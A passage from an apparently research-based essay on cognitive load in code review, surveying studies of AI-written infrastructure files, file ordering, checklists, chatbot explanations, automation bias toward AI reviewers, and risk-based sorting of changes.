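Overall, configurations from each model setup had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many warnings per resource as those written by people. Some of these warnings flagged things the models had been told to include. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 tasks included a request for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote logins. Without those tasks, every setup still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. Only 10 to 15 tasks left security entirely to the model, which is too few to show what models do by default.

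The comparison has other weaknesses. The human templates came from public collections of production-style and reference files, which are probably tidier than what engineers write under time pressure. Shaw also warns that his program undercounted the resources in AI-written files for Kubernetes and CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code format. These made up about a fifth of the AI-written files. An undercount raises the warnings per resource and makes a file look smaller than it is, so it may have inflated the gap among the smallest files. The Terraform counts are more reliable and give 4.60 warnings per resource for AI-written files and 2.75 for human-written ones, but this comparison doesn't match the files for size.

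Shaw argues that small files get the least review because a five-line definition "reads as obviously correct", even though small files are where AI-written files compare worst with human-written ones. The argument is reasonable, but he did not study reviewers.

Some models do much better when the prompt asks for security. Vargas and colleagues found that none of the valid files Claude Opus 4 wrote without security instructions passed the Checkov scanner, but 23.1% passed when the prompt listed the exact rules. With the same detailed instructions, 92.5% passed Trivy, another scanner, when the researchers ignored its low-severity warnings. The share of files that count as faulty therefore depends heavily on which scanner's rules are used.

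*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) found a smaller difference between agents and people in real projects, though for another kind of problem. The study drew 2,645 matched pairs from 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure files. Each pair had one pull request by an agent and one by a person in the same project at about the same time. Agents introduced at least one sign of waste or poor organization, such as oversized servers or too many resources in one file, in 10.4% of cases, and people did so in 10.3%.

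This doesn't contradict Shaw, because Barrak and colleagues didn't count security problems in these pairs. The developers in their study could also correct an agent's work before submitting it, whereas Shaw scanned the models' uncorrected output.

But agents' pull requests were much larger. The median was 302 changed lines when a developer submitted the agent's work and 247 when the agent's role was declared, compared with 71 for people. The extra length may lower the share of faults that reviewers find, as in Baum's experiment.

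### Do reviewers miss the faults?

All these studies examined files or merge records. No published experiment appears to have planted faults in infrastructure files and counted how many a reviewer found, so there is no detection rate to compare with those from Baum's experiment.

Merge records are a poor measure of whether reviewers catch faults. Within the same project, pull requests with an agent's work were less likely to be merged than people's, by 4.0 percentage points when a developer submitted them and 10.4 points when the agent's role was declared. Reviewers may have been catching faults, but the records often include no reason for a refusal. Barrak and colleagues estimate that 54% of the refused pull requests in the first group and 75% in the second were closed without a stated reason. They read 60 refused agent pull requests and found only four whose closure explicitly concerned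 an agent having done the work.

An experiment would also need experts to agree on what counts as a fault, and they may not. Shaw asked three cloud-security practitioners whether a sample of his tasks tested a meaningful security decision. Their agreement scored 0.059, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that they would disagree about a particular file, because they were rating descriptions of tasks, and such scores can be low when most items get the same rating. But if they did disagree, the share of faults that reviewers missed would depend on who had written the list of faults.

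The closest study of people reviewing configurations concerns build files, which tell a tool how to turn source code into a working program. Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh (2023), in *Code Review of Build System Specifications*, examined review records from two large open-source communities, Qt and Eclipse. Reviewers discussed changes to build files less than half as often as changes to other code. Their comments on build files were more likely to point out a defect than earlier research had found for ordinary code. Nine developers interviewed for the study said that many colleagues neither understood build systems nor took much interest in them, and that review tools offered little help. This suggests that reviewers overlook problems in build files, but the records can't show how many problems there were.

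Outage reports show that faulty configurations can pass review. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, described one case in its post-mortem of the outage it had on July 2, 2019. An engineer wrote a firewall rule to detect a type of attack. A colleague approved the pull request, the automated tests passed, and the rule went live worldwide. It contained a text-matching pattern that could need an enormous number of steps to check a single web request. The rule used up the capacity of the processors that handled web traffic, making many sites unreachable for 27 minutes.

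A reviewer who knew about such patterns might have spotted this one in the diff, but its effect also depended on the rest of the system. Weeks earlier, someone had accidentally removed a safeguard that limited how much processor time a rule could use. The tests checked whether rules worked, but not how much processor time they took. The company's procedure also allowed a routine rule to go live everywhere at once.

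A person, not an AI, wrote the Cloudflare rule, and one outage can't show how often reviewers catch such faults. But it does show that a reviewer may need to know that a safeguard has been removed. Cloudflare restored the safeguard and decided to release such rules in stages, which limits the damage from faults that reviewers miss.

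## Which ways of presenting a change reduce load?

Releasing a change in stages limits the harm from faults that reviewers miss, and presenting the change better might help them miss fewer. A review tool can split a change, reorder its files, add a checklist or show the surrounding code, all without an AI system judging whether the code is right. Designers hope these aids will remove extraneous load. Reviewers often ask for them, but experiments have so far produced little evidence that they help reviewers find more faults.

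### Untangling a mixed change

Developers often put unrelated edits into one pull request, such as a new feature and a cleanup of old code. Researchers call this a tangled change. The reviewer has to work out what each edit is for before judging whether the edit is correct. This sorting is extraneous load, because splitting the edits into two pull requests would remove it without changing any code.

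*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students reviewed two changes to a simple arcade game. They first added three small features to the game so that they knew its code. One change programmed an enemy's behavior, and the other moved a method shared by all the enemies into a common place. Half the participants saw both changes in a single pull request, and half saw them in two. The changes came to about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted faults.

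| Measure | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, of 42 possible | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes | 0.66 |

Splitting the mixed pull request did not help reviewers find more faults or finish sooner. It did seem to reduce false alarms, meaning objections to correct code. For example, one reviewer of the mixed pull request complained that only one class used a certain method, when others used it too. But the result rests on seven comments, and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes. The usual correction for just the three kinds of comment would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the result would not meet it.

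The study did not measure load directly. Afterwards, both groups said the code was about equally easy to understand and navigate, and they did equally well on questions about its purpose, but the group with separate pull requests rated the changes as better organized. A hundred lines may have been too few to overload anyone, even with the changes mixed together.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Tao and Kim (2015) built a tool that separates mixed changes and had students do review tasks with and without it. According to di Biase and colleagues, who call the evaluation preliminary, the students did better with the separated changes in about the same time. Baum and colleagues describe the benefit as better understanding of the code, which doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice a fault.

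### What falls between two small changes

Teams also split related work into smaller changes, because reviewers find a larger share of the faults when a change is small. The reviewer then has less to hold in mind at once, but may no longer see how the parts fit together.

A change with ten edits contains 45 pairs of edits that could conflict (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If a developer splits it into two changes of five edits, each contains 10 pairs, so the two reviews cover 20 pairs. The other 25 pairs have one edit in each change. If the two changes are unrelated, nobody needs to check those 25 pairs, and splitting safely removes more than half of the comparisons. If they are related, any of the 25 pairs could contain a delocalized fault that neither review covers.

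Suppose the agent that switched the timeout to milliseconds but overlooked `reports.py` had submitted its two edits as separate pull requests. The first would change 30 to 30000 in `settings.yaml`. If someone merged it alone, both programs would wait more than eight hours for a dead server until the second was merged. The second would remove a multiplication from `checkout.py`, and a reviewer would need to know about the first to judge that edit.

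Splitting the change might also have an unintended benefit. A reviewer who sees the setting change without a matching edit has a reason to ask which programs need updating, whereas that question already seems answered when the edit to `checkout.py` is shown beside it.

Timings from Di Biase and colleagues suggest that moving between pull requests slows reviewers down, although the researchers did not set out to test faults of this kind. After finding one fault, people with two pull requests took a median of 375 seconds to find another, compared with 222 seconds for people with one. The researchers suspect that the extra time went into closing one pull request and getting to know the next. Only six people in each group found a second fault, so the difference could be due to chance.

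A sensible rule is to separate edits with different purposes and keep together everything that has to change for the same reason. The evidence for this rule is indirect, but following it would at least mean that the same reviewer sees both timeout edits.

### Six principles for ordering files

Most popular review tools list files alphabetically. In 2017, Baum and colleagues used observations and surveys of reviewers to propose six principles for a better order. They wanted to remove the load of remembering one edit while looking for its counterpart.

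Suppose the timeout pull request also contains a small, unrelated edit to `login.py`. Alphabetical order puts that file between `checkout.py` and `settings.yaml`, whose edits have to agree. Reviewers also see the removed multiplication in `checkout.py` before the new unit in `settings.yaml` that explains it.

| Principle | In the timeout change |
|---|---|
| 1. Put related edits as close together as possible | `settings.yaml` goes next to `checkout.py` |
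| 2. Give information before the reader needs it | `settings.yaml` comes first, because it shows the new value |
| 3. If these two conflict, keep related edits together | Even if `login.py` contained a helpful comment, it should not go between the pair |
| 4. Treat closely related edits as one unit when arranging the rest | The pair moves together if the tool sorts the other files |
| 5. The closest two edits can be is on the screen at the same time | Both one-line edits fit on one screen |
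| 6. Use rules the reviewer can understand, and make the grouping visible | A heading says "Timeout setting and code that reads it" |

Baum's team also turned the principles into a formal way to compare orders. If edits *a* and *b* are related and *c* is not, then both (*a*, *b*, *c*) and (*c*, *a*, *b*) are better than (*a*, *c*, *b*), which separates the related edits. The theory doesn't rank the two better orders, so `login.py` can go first or last. A better order should let reviewers find at least as many faults per hour, and sometimes more.

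The principles arrange only edited code, so even a perfect order would leave out `reports.py`.

The evidence that a better order helps is thin. Baum and colleagues got an inconclusive result in their own experiment, where 22 people felt they understood the better-ordered change better and 18 felt the opposite. They also describe a study by Geffen and Maoz (2016) on the order of methods within a class. People tended to understand code faster when methods that call each other were close together, especially if they had less experience, but the result was not statistically significant either.

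### How reviewers work around the alphabet

Reviewers don't always follow the alphabetical order in which files appear on the screen. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) examined the first round of comments on 23,241 pull requests in 100 Java and Python projects on GitHub. In 44.6% of the pull requests, the reviewer went back at least once to comment on a file higher up the list.

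These reviewers did not all go through files in the same order. About 21% of them commented on files from the largest edit to the smallest, and about 18% began with the files most similar to the pull request's title and description. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since most involved only a few files, and two files can be ordered in only two ways. In longer reviews, people kept closer to alphabetical order, perhaps because they fell back on it when the change was too big for them to plan an order of their own.

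Reviewers who commented on files out of alphabetical order covered slightly more of the files, 42.1% compared with 39.0%. Bouraffa and colleagues therefore suggest that tools should support other orders. However, the difference may arise because people who comment on more files are more likely to break alphabetical order by chance. Someone commenting on files in random order would match the alphabet half the time with two files, but only one time in six with three. The order of comments also may not match the order in which people read the files, and the study did not count faults.

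For *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) asked the 1,355 developers mentioned earlier, recruited mainly from 182 open-source projects, what they thought of alphabetical order. Of those who gave an opinion, 53.9% called it suboptimal, 10.2% called it optimal, and the rest were neutral. Its defenders mostly said it was predictable, or good enough for small changes.

The survey's abstract gives 57.6%, the figure quoted earlier, as the share of respondents who said that alphabetical order increases context switching, but in the results this is the share who read files in some other order. The abstract also says that 63.9% were concerned about missing bugs, but most of these people had answered "maybe" when asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to find bugs, and only about 8% had answered "yes".

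About 41% of respondents said they reorder files in their heads or with other tools. One described keeping "the next 3-6 elements of my own order in my mind", which would use up most or all of the roughly four chunks that Cowan estimated working memory can hold. Others said they had written comments that became irrelevant when they reached a later file. A better file order could remove the need for mental reordering and prevent these wasted comments, even if it did not help reviewers find more faults.

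Reviewers differ in the order they would choose. They gave 489 answers in favor of following the dependencies between files, 452 for grouping by module or purpose, and 405 for putting the most critical changes first. About 63% wanted to be able to choose the order themselves. Many expected to work 10–25% faster, but nobody measured whether they did.

Bouraffa and colleagues describe two tests of other file orders. In the IntelliJ IDEA project, Bagirov and colleagues found that sorting files by the size of the edit put those that needed attention nearer the top than alphabetical order did. This could help because reviewers tend to give later files less attention, but the study compared only the orders and did not measure how well people reviewed. Olewicki and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers use an order based on a model's predictions of which files needed attention. The reviewers wrote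 23% more comments than with alphanumeric order. More comments don't necessarily mean more faults found, and some of the benefit may have come from the model's predictions about the code.

### A checklist, with and without fixed steps

With a checklist, reviewers don't have to remember what to look for while they read. In cognitive load theory, this is a form of signaling. The 2022 checklist experiment mentioned earlier tested whether a checklist lowers load and whether reviewers then find more faults.

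The researchers hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and randomly assigned each to no guidance, a checklist or a guided checklist. The plain checklist had 18 items, some about the whole change and others about each class or method. Reviewers could use the items in any order, though the tool warned them if they tried to finish with some unmarked.

The guided checklist had the same items but led reviewers through the change one class or method at a time. It highlighted that code, showed only the relevant items, and did not move on until the reviewer had marked them. This breaks the task into segments, reduces searching and leaves less to remember, so it should have lowered load more than the plain checklist.

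Every participant reviewed the three changes from Baum's experiment. After each change, they answered 12 questions about how demanding the task was and how much effort they had put in.

Most of the participants did not regularly review code. The 67 people in the final analysis found an average of 12.5% of the faults in the small change, compared with 59% for Baum's reviewers, and an even smaller share in the large changes.

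| Change | Average share of faults found | Guided checklist, compared with no guidance | Plain checklist, compared with no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 31 lines | 12.5% | More faults found, but not after adjustment | No clear difference |
| Large, 490 lines | 7.5% | Fewer faults found after adjustment | No clear difference |
| Large, 233 lines but more complex | 2.4% | No clear difference | More faults found per minute, and a weaker sign of more faults overall |

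The adjustment accounted for reported load, stress, review time and hours already worked that day. Review time matters because people with the guided checklist took half an hour longer over the experiment, on average. If the checklist helped with the small change, it may have done so by making them look for longer.

People found so few faults that a few chance detections could have changed the result. The 233-line change had ten faults, so an average of 2.4% means at most about 16 detections among all 67 people. The researchers also made 12 comparisons between a checklist and no guidance (two checklists, three changes, and both the share and the speed of faults found). They reported differences with p-values up to 0.1, so about one such difference would be expected by chance even if neither checklist had any effect. They concluded that they could not show a strong link between guidance and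 performance.

The researchers knew which faults were in the code and made sure that at least one checklist item was relevant to each. A team's own checklists would lack this advantage.

They suspect that the guided version did worse on large changes because it left people too little freedom. In the timeout example, an item such as "for each changed setting, check every program that reads it" could lead a reviewer to `reports.py`, but a guided checklist that stopped only at code in the change would not, however carefully the reviewer followed it.

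Other researchers have designed reading techniques specifically for delocalized faults. Dunsmore and colleagues developed one in which the reader builds an understanding of the program from summaries of its parts. Baum and colleagues report that this technique did not significantly increase the share of faults found, although a later experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues (2004) found that it improved efficiency. Many such techniques aim to make the reader more active, not to reduce load, so they address Endsley's concern about passive supervisors more than Sweller's about overloaded students.

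### Should a tool aim for lower load?

In the checklist study, reviewers who reported higher load found more of the faults in the small change, and found them faster. They also found more in the 490-line change, though the evidence for that was weaker. The researchers had expected people with lower load to review better.

The most likely explanation is effort, because the load score combined how hard the task was with how hard the person tried. Someone who skims a change can find nothing and truthfully report little effort. Greater skill is a less likely explanation, because people with more experience of Java and code review tended to report lower load. Finding a fault may also have led people to believe they had worked hard, since they answered the questions after reviewing.

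A reviewer may use the capacity freed by a better layout to compare more of the code, and so try just as hard as before. A questionnaire that includes effort may then show no drop, so such a result doesn't refute cognitive load theory.

The result undermines the idea that a lower load score means a better review tool. Putting the two timeout edits side by side would lower load by sparing the reviewer a search. Collapsing `checkout.py` under the label "minor edit" would also lower load, but by discouraging the reviewer from checking that file at all. Only a count of the faults reviewers find can distinguish these two changes.

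However, a checklist can both reduce load and improve reviews. On the 233-line change, the plain checklist lowered reported load (p < 0.01), and people who used it found more faults per minute. The theory predicts this for a difficult task, although it happened on only one of the three changes. The guided checklist had no measurable effect on load, despite having more features designed to reduce it. Experienced reviewers might respond differently to both checklists, since guidance that helps novices can hinder experts.

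The participants also struggled to understand the code. On average, they correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about each large change. A checklist can remind someone to compare two parts of a program, but the reminder is little use if they don't know what either part does.

### Code that isn't in the diff

Splitting, ordering and checklists all leave the reviewer to find `reports.py`. A tool could instead list every place that reads an edited setting, including places that nobody changed:

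```
settings.yaml   request_timeout: 30000                        changed
checkout.py     connect(timeout_ms=request_timeout)           changed
reports.py      connect(timeout_ms=request_timeout * 1000)    not changed
```

An ordinary text search can produce this list without evaluating the code. The list removes the extraneous load of searching, although the reviewer still has to make the comparison. But a long list, like a long Terraform plan, gives the reviewer more to read.

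Reviewers want help seeing how files relate to each other. When Rahman and colleagues asked what makes changes with several files hard to review, 836 of 2,093 answers were about working out the effects across files, 439 were about keeping track of how files depend on each other, and 312 were about checking that nothing was missing, which one developer called catching "errors of omission". Only 24 were about changes that were too large or badly organized. In answer to a question about improvements, reviewers asked 427 times for links to related files, whether or not the change had touched them.

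Some reviewers already get this context by opening the code in their own editor, where they can follow a name to every place that uses it. One called this slow and tedious, and another said it made the changes harder to see. The diff and the editor each show only part of what the reviewer needs, so the reviewer has to remember one while looking at the other, which is a case of split attention.

The screen recordings made by di Biase and colleagues suggest that context is useful. Participants could browse the rest of the game's code, and the researchers noted what they were trying to learn before each comment. For 25 of the 37 faults found, reviewers had tried to learn what else referred to the changed code. Reviewers who went straight from the purpose of a change to whether it was correct found the other 12, and also raised three of the seven false alarms. But the researchers counted only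 the steps that ended in a fault or a false alarm, so they may have left out many other reviewers who looked at the context and noticed nothing.

None of these experiments gave some reviewers more surrounding code than others, so they can't show whether a list of unchanged uses would help reviewers find more faults. Such a list is the design that best fits the timeout fault, but only reasoning and what reviewers say they want support it.

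The evidence on reading tests first is better. A test shows what the code is supposed to do, so reading it first follows Baum's principle of giving information before the reader needs it. Bouraffa and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 93 developers did more than 150 reviews using different strategies. Those who started with the tests found more of the faults in the tests but the same share of the faults in the main code. Knowing the intended behavior sooner apparently did not help them see where the main code departed from it.

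Diagrams look no more promising, judging by the requirements experiment by Broccia and colleagues, though its participants were not reading diffs.

### The designs compared

| Design | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating unrelated edits | Less sorting, so more faults found | Fewer false alarms; no clear difference in faults found, time or felt difficulty | Weak: 28 people and one small change |
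| Splitting related edits | Less to hold in mind, but faults between the parts are easier to miss | Not tested in these experiments | Reasoning only |
| Putting related edits together | Less to remember, so more faults per hour | Reviewers want it; results on faults are inconclusive | Good for preference, weak for faults |
| Reading tests first | Earlier knowledge of what the code should do | More faults found in tests, the same share in the main code | Moderate: one experiment with 93 developers |
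| Plain checklist | Less to remember, so more faults found | Lower reported load and more faults per minute on one large change | Weak: mostly novices, who found very few faults |
| Guided checklist | A larger reduction in load than the plain checklist | No clear effect on load; mixed results on faults; half an hour longer | Weak, for the same reason |
| Unchanged code beside the diff | Less searching, and facts the diff lacks | Reviewers want it; effect on faults not tested in these experiments | Preference only |
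| Diagrams | Less to piece together from text | Almost no average difference when inspecting requirements | Indirect: no diffs involved |

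## Do AI explanations and AI reviewers lighten the load?

Even with a better file order or a checklist, the reviewer still has to work out what the code does and whether it is right. A chatbot can explain the code, an AI reviewer can list its faults, and an AI sorting system can choose which changes a person needs to read. These tools leave the reviewer less to work out, but the reviewer has to read their output and decide whether to believe it.

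### Reading code with a chatbot

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) measured how a chatbot affects cognitive load, using a method from research on distracted driving. A small motor on the participant's shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the participant presses a button on their thumb as soon as they feel it. They press more slowly when the main task takes up more capacity. This is a secondary task, like foot tapping, but it relies on touch, so it doesn't interfere with reading.

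Twenty computer science students read six Java programs, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one program of each length, they could ask Google's chatbot Gemini any question on a second screen. They read each program for two and a half to six minutes, then answered four multiple-choice questions with the code still in view but without the chatbot. Finally, they filled in the NASA-TLX and rated how difficult the task had been.

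| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time while reading | Baseline | 12.7% longer |
| Reaction time during the quiz | Baseline | 6.9% longer |
| Reaction time overall | Baseline | 11.2% longer |
| Vibrations answered | 97% | 93% |
| Average quiz score, out of 4 | 3.23 | 3.22 |
| Quizzes with all four answers right | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Rated workload and difficulty | Baseline | No reliable difference |

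For someone who normally responds in half a second, 11.2% is about 56 milliseconds. Nobody knows how reaction time converts into working memory used, so this doesn't mean that load was 11.2% higher, and the direction of the change matters more than its size. White and colleagues attribute the increase to students having to understand the code and manage the chatbot at the same time. Typing doesn't explain it, because the researchers discarded responses that students made while typing.

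Reactions were also slower during the quiz, when students no longer had the chatbot. The researchers suggest that students who had used it understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. Some students' comments support this. About a quarter let the explanations largely replace the code, including one who "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". But the students may also have been more tired after a harder reading phase, and they scored as well as they did without AI.

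The title slightly overstates the results. The students rated the work about as hard with AI as without it, not easier, and 20 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. The statistical model accounted for differences in people's usual reaction time, but not in how much AI slowed them. If the slowdown varied a lot from person to person, the main result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests.

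The scores show little about whether AI helps people understand code. More than half the quizzes had a perfect score, so there was little room for improvement, and harder programs might have shown a benefit. The participants were also novices, and half never or rarely used AI models. Professionals with a chatbot built into their editor would not have to look back and forth between two screens. The programs had no planted faults, so the experiment can't show whether the extra load made students worse at review. If extra load comes from comparing the explanation with the code, it can even be a good sign, as it may have been in the checklist experiment.

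### Ratings from ordinary work

In a study by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues, 21 professional developers at SAP logged 382 tasks and reported higher load on those they did with AI. The difference was about one point on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for the type and length of the task. The same model predicts an equal increase for a task that lasts nearly two and a half hours longer.

Yet when asked about AI in general, these developers tended to agree that it reduced their mental effort. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that developers base general opinions on their most memorable or recent experiences, while their ratings of single tasks also reflect routine work. If so, a company that asks its reviewers once a year whether AI makes review easier will get a more favorable answer than one that asks after each review.

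AI may not have caused the extra load in the SAP figures, because the developers chose when to use it and may have turned to it for their hardest problems. Self-selection could also explain why people in the Microsoft survey who used AI for their own reviews reported slightly more trouble keeping up. AI won't necessarily reduce load, but in controlled sessions from the same SAP project, GitHub's AI assistant Copilot lowered rated workload when developers used it in a way that suited the task.

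### Accepting comments and accepting silence

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the timeout example, an AI reviewer might wrongly comment that `checkout.py` still needs to multiply the setting by 1000. A developer who trusted the comment would restore the multiplication and break a working program. Or the AI reviewer might post no comment, and the human reviewer might conclude that the change is safe and never search for `reports.py`. The second error is harder to notice because the human reviewer has no comment to disagree with.

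Relying on a machine is a bias only when people check its work less than they should, given its accuracy. If an AI reviewer finds most faults, reading its comments first is a sensible use of limited attention. To detect the bias, researchers need to know where the AI was wrong and what people would have found without it.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small Java and Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 programs. Most of the issues would make the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional faults. Reviewers started with no existing review, with a review by GPT-4, or with a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers had compiled but presented as AI-generated. Each condition had 24 reviews.

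| Average per review, unless stated | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they were given | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues they added themselves (by subtraction) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
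| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If people alone find 50%, independently of what the AI finds, the two together should find about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). The developers given GPT-4's reviews found 50%, no more than those who worked alone, apparently because they used the AI's comments in place of part of their own search.

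This isn't conclusive evidence of automation bias. GPT-4 may have found only the issues that people would have found anyway, in which case 50% is the expected result. Reviewers would also add fewer issues of their own because the list already contained the obvious ones. Where they looked is better evidence. Each review covered about as many lines with AI as without, but different people's reviews overlapped more because they concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. So if two people review a change after reading the same AI comments, the second will probably add less than a second reviewer normally would.

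The experiment is also too small to show that the AI made no difference. Judging by the standard error in the researchers' model, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a given issue.

GPT-4 mostly helped reviewers find minor issues. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, while the additional issues GPT-4 reported averaged 1.6. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

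Neither kind of AI review saved time. Even reviewers given a complete and correct review took as long as those given none, which Tufano and colleagues attribute to having to interpret each comment and check it against the code. This is evidence against the first form of automation bias, since reviewers who accepted comments blindly would have finished sooner. But every comment in the complete review was right, so we can't tell from that condition whether reviewers would have caught a wrong one. Reviewers were no more confident with AI than without it.

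Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review to human reviewers only after they have submitted their own comments. This would keep their search for problems independent, but the AI couldn't spare them any of that search.

### Newer AI reviewers and the faults they miss

Current models find far more bugs than GPT-4 did. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had found during the original review or later. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. All but one of the researchers are at Microsoft, which owns the software they used to run the models.

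Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their sample. They chose 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that reviewers had missed, so the 50% catch rate for people results from that choice and doesn't estimate how well people review. Opus 5 found 321 (64.2%) of the bugs that reviewers had missed, which brings the combined total to 821 out of 1,000. The calculation assumes that people who see the AI's comments will still find every bug they found without them, and Tufano's experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

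The models had trouble with much the same changes as people do. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times higher if it was visible in the diff. The odds were lower in larger changes and in changes that mixed code with other material such as tests and configuration. On 800 further changes from two very large company codebases, the models' performance dropped by up to 25.5%. In those codebases, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

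AI reviewers are therefore most reliable on localized faults, which put the least strain on a person's working memory. They can still help with delocalized faults because they can search a whole codebase without fatigue. But in some of the failures that Yang and colleagues examined, the model treated a misleading pull request description or code comment as true. A description claiming that every program now uses milliseconds could mislead AI and human reviewers in the same way.

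The test did not penalize false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change, and at most a few of them could concern the known bug. The others may have been useful, trivial or wrong, and a reviewer would have to read them to find out.

### How often do AI comments lead to changes?

Developers have acted on few of the comments from older tools. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared comments from four AI review tools on GitHub with people's comments in the same projects. The last column below is 1 divided by the share of comments that led to a change, which is roughly how many comments someone reads for each one acted on.

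| Who or what wrote the comment | Share that led to a change | Comments read per change |
|---|---|---|
| `code-review-gpt` | 0.9% | 111 |
| `ChatGPT-CodeReview` | 4.2% | 24 |
| `ai-codereviewer` | 6.5% | 15 |
| `ai-pr-reviewer` | 19.2% | 5 |
| People | 60.0% | 1.7 |

The first two tools comment on whole files, so a reader has to work out which lines a suggestion refers to, which is another case of split attention. The other two comment on specific blocks of edits, and developers acted on their comments more often. Developers also acted more often on comments that were short or included code. About 40% of the comments from `ChatGPT-CodeReview` contained no specific suggestion, so reading them was wasted effort.

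These percentages don't measure accuracy. A developer can ignore a correct warning or make a pointless edit to satisfy a wrong one. The researchers selected the tools in January 2025, and most of them ran on models that companies have since replaced, so the figures show how much noise a reviewer could face then, not what to expect from a current model.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who adopted Copilot's AI reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025, with others who had not adopted it, or not yet. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests by people became smaller, which should make each one easier to review. The number of pull requests by people rose in the first month and then fell below the comparison group's,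 while pull requests from automated accounts kept increasing.

Xu and colleagues argue that the AI reviewer encouraged more submissions. That may be part of the explanation, but maintainers chose when to adopt the reviewer, and may have done so when their projects were getting busier or when they started using other AI tools.

At any given time, maintainers were about 4% more likely to merge a person's pull request that Copilot had reviewed, and about 21% less likely to merge an automated account's, than to merge a pull request without a Copilot review. That comparison group included all pull requests without a Copilot review, whoever wrote them, so the 21% figure may reflect how maintainers treat automated accounts rather than the effect of the AI reviewer. Faster merging could mean cleaner code or less careful reading, and the researchers measured neither cognitive load nor faults found.

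Practitioners disagree about the benefits too. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, some report that automated review catches real defects, particularly across files, while others say its comments focus on style and miss what matters.

### Giving the reviewer something to check

A reviewer who wants to verify an AI comment usually has to reason through the code. Yang and colleagues found that even Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps, so most of its comments come from reading the code. A tool could reduce the reviewer's work by showing what the program does when it runs, or by marking the parts that most need checking. The timeout shows what three such aids could reveal.

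| Aid | What the reviewer sees | When it would reveal the timeout fault |
|---|---|---|
| Generated test | "If the server doesn't answer, the program gives up after 30 seconds" | If the test also runs on `reports.py` |
| Live program values | `timeout_ms = 30000000` beside the line in `reports.py` | If the tool runs and displays `reports.py` |
| Highlighting of uncertain code | Color on the parts the model was least sure of | Probably never, because the model didn't write the faulty line |

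A test lets the reviewer judge what the code should do instead of tracing how it works. Deciding whether a program should give up after 30 seconds is easier than following a value through two files and a change of units. But an agent that overlooked `reports.py` when editing the code is likely to overlook it again when writing the tests. The reviewer might then take a passing test for `checkout.py` as evidence that the whole change is correct. Having someone else, or a model that hasn't seen the edit, specify the expected behavior would reduce this risk.

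A tool that prints each value beside its line of code saves the reviewer from tracing values mentally. In Crichton's experiments, people lost track of values after about eight lines of simple sums. The tool shows values only for the inputs it ran, so a reviewer who sees a sensible value for one input still has to think of the others.

Highlighting shows the reviewer where to look instead of supplying a fact. It is a form of signaling, and it helps only to the extent that the model's uncertainty matches its errors. If the agent was sure of both timeout edits, the tool would leave them unmarked and a reviewer who relied on the color would skip them, which is again the second form of automation bias. A cautious design would also mark code that depends on the edited setting, however confident the model was.

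All three could add to the load as well as reduce it, since a reviewer has to take in tests, values and colors as well as the diff. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in reviewing AI-authored changes, and for research into which kinds of evidence improve review. A good trial would include some misleading evidence, such as a passing test that covers only one of the two programs. Otherwise the trial could show that people work faster with an aid, but not whether they notice when the aid is misleading.

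### Sorting changes by risk

If software approves low-risk changes by itself, as Meta's RADAR does, the reviewer doesn't have to open them, which saves more effort than any explanation could. The downside depends on how many faulty changes the software approves.

The reviewer in the earlier example checks 80 changes a day, four of them faulty. When rushed, this reviewer catches 40% of the faults and misses 2.4 a day. Suppose a sorter approves 40 of the changes, and the reviewer uses the extra time to catch 60% of the faults in the other 40.

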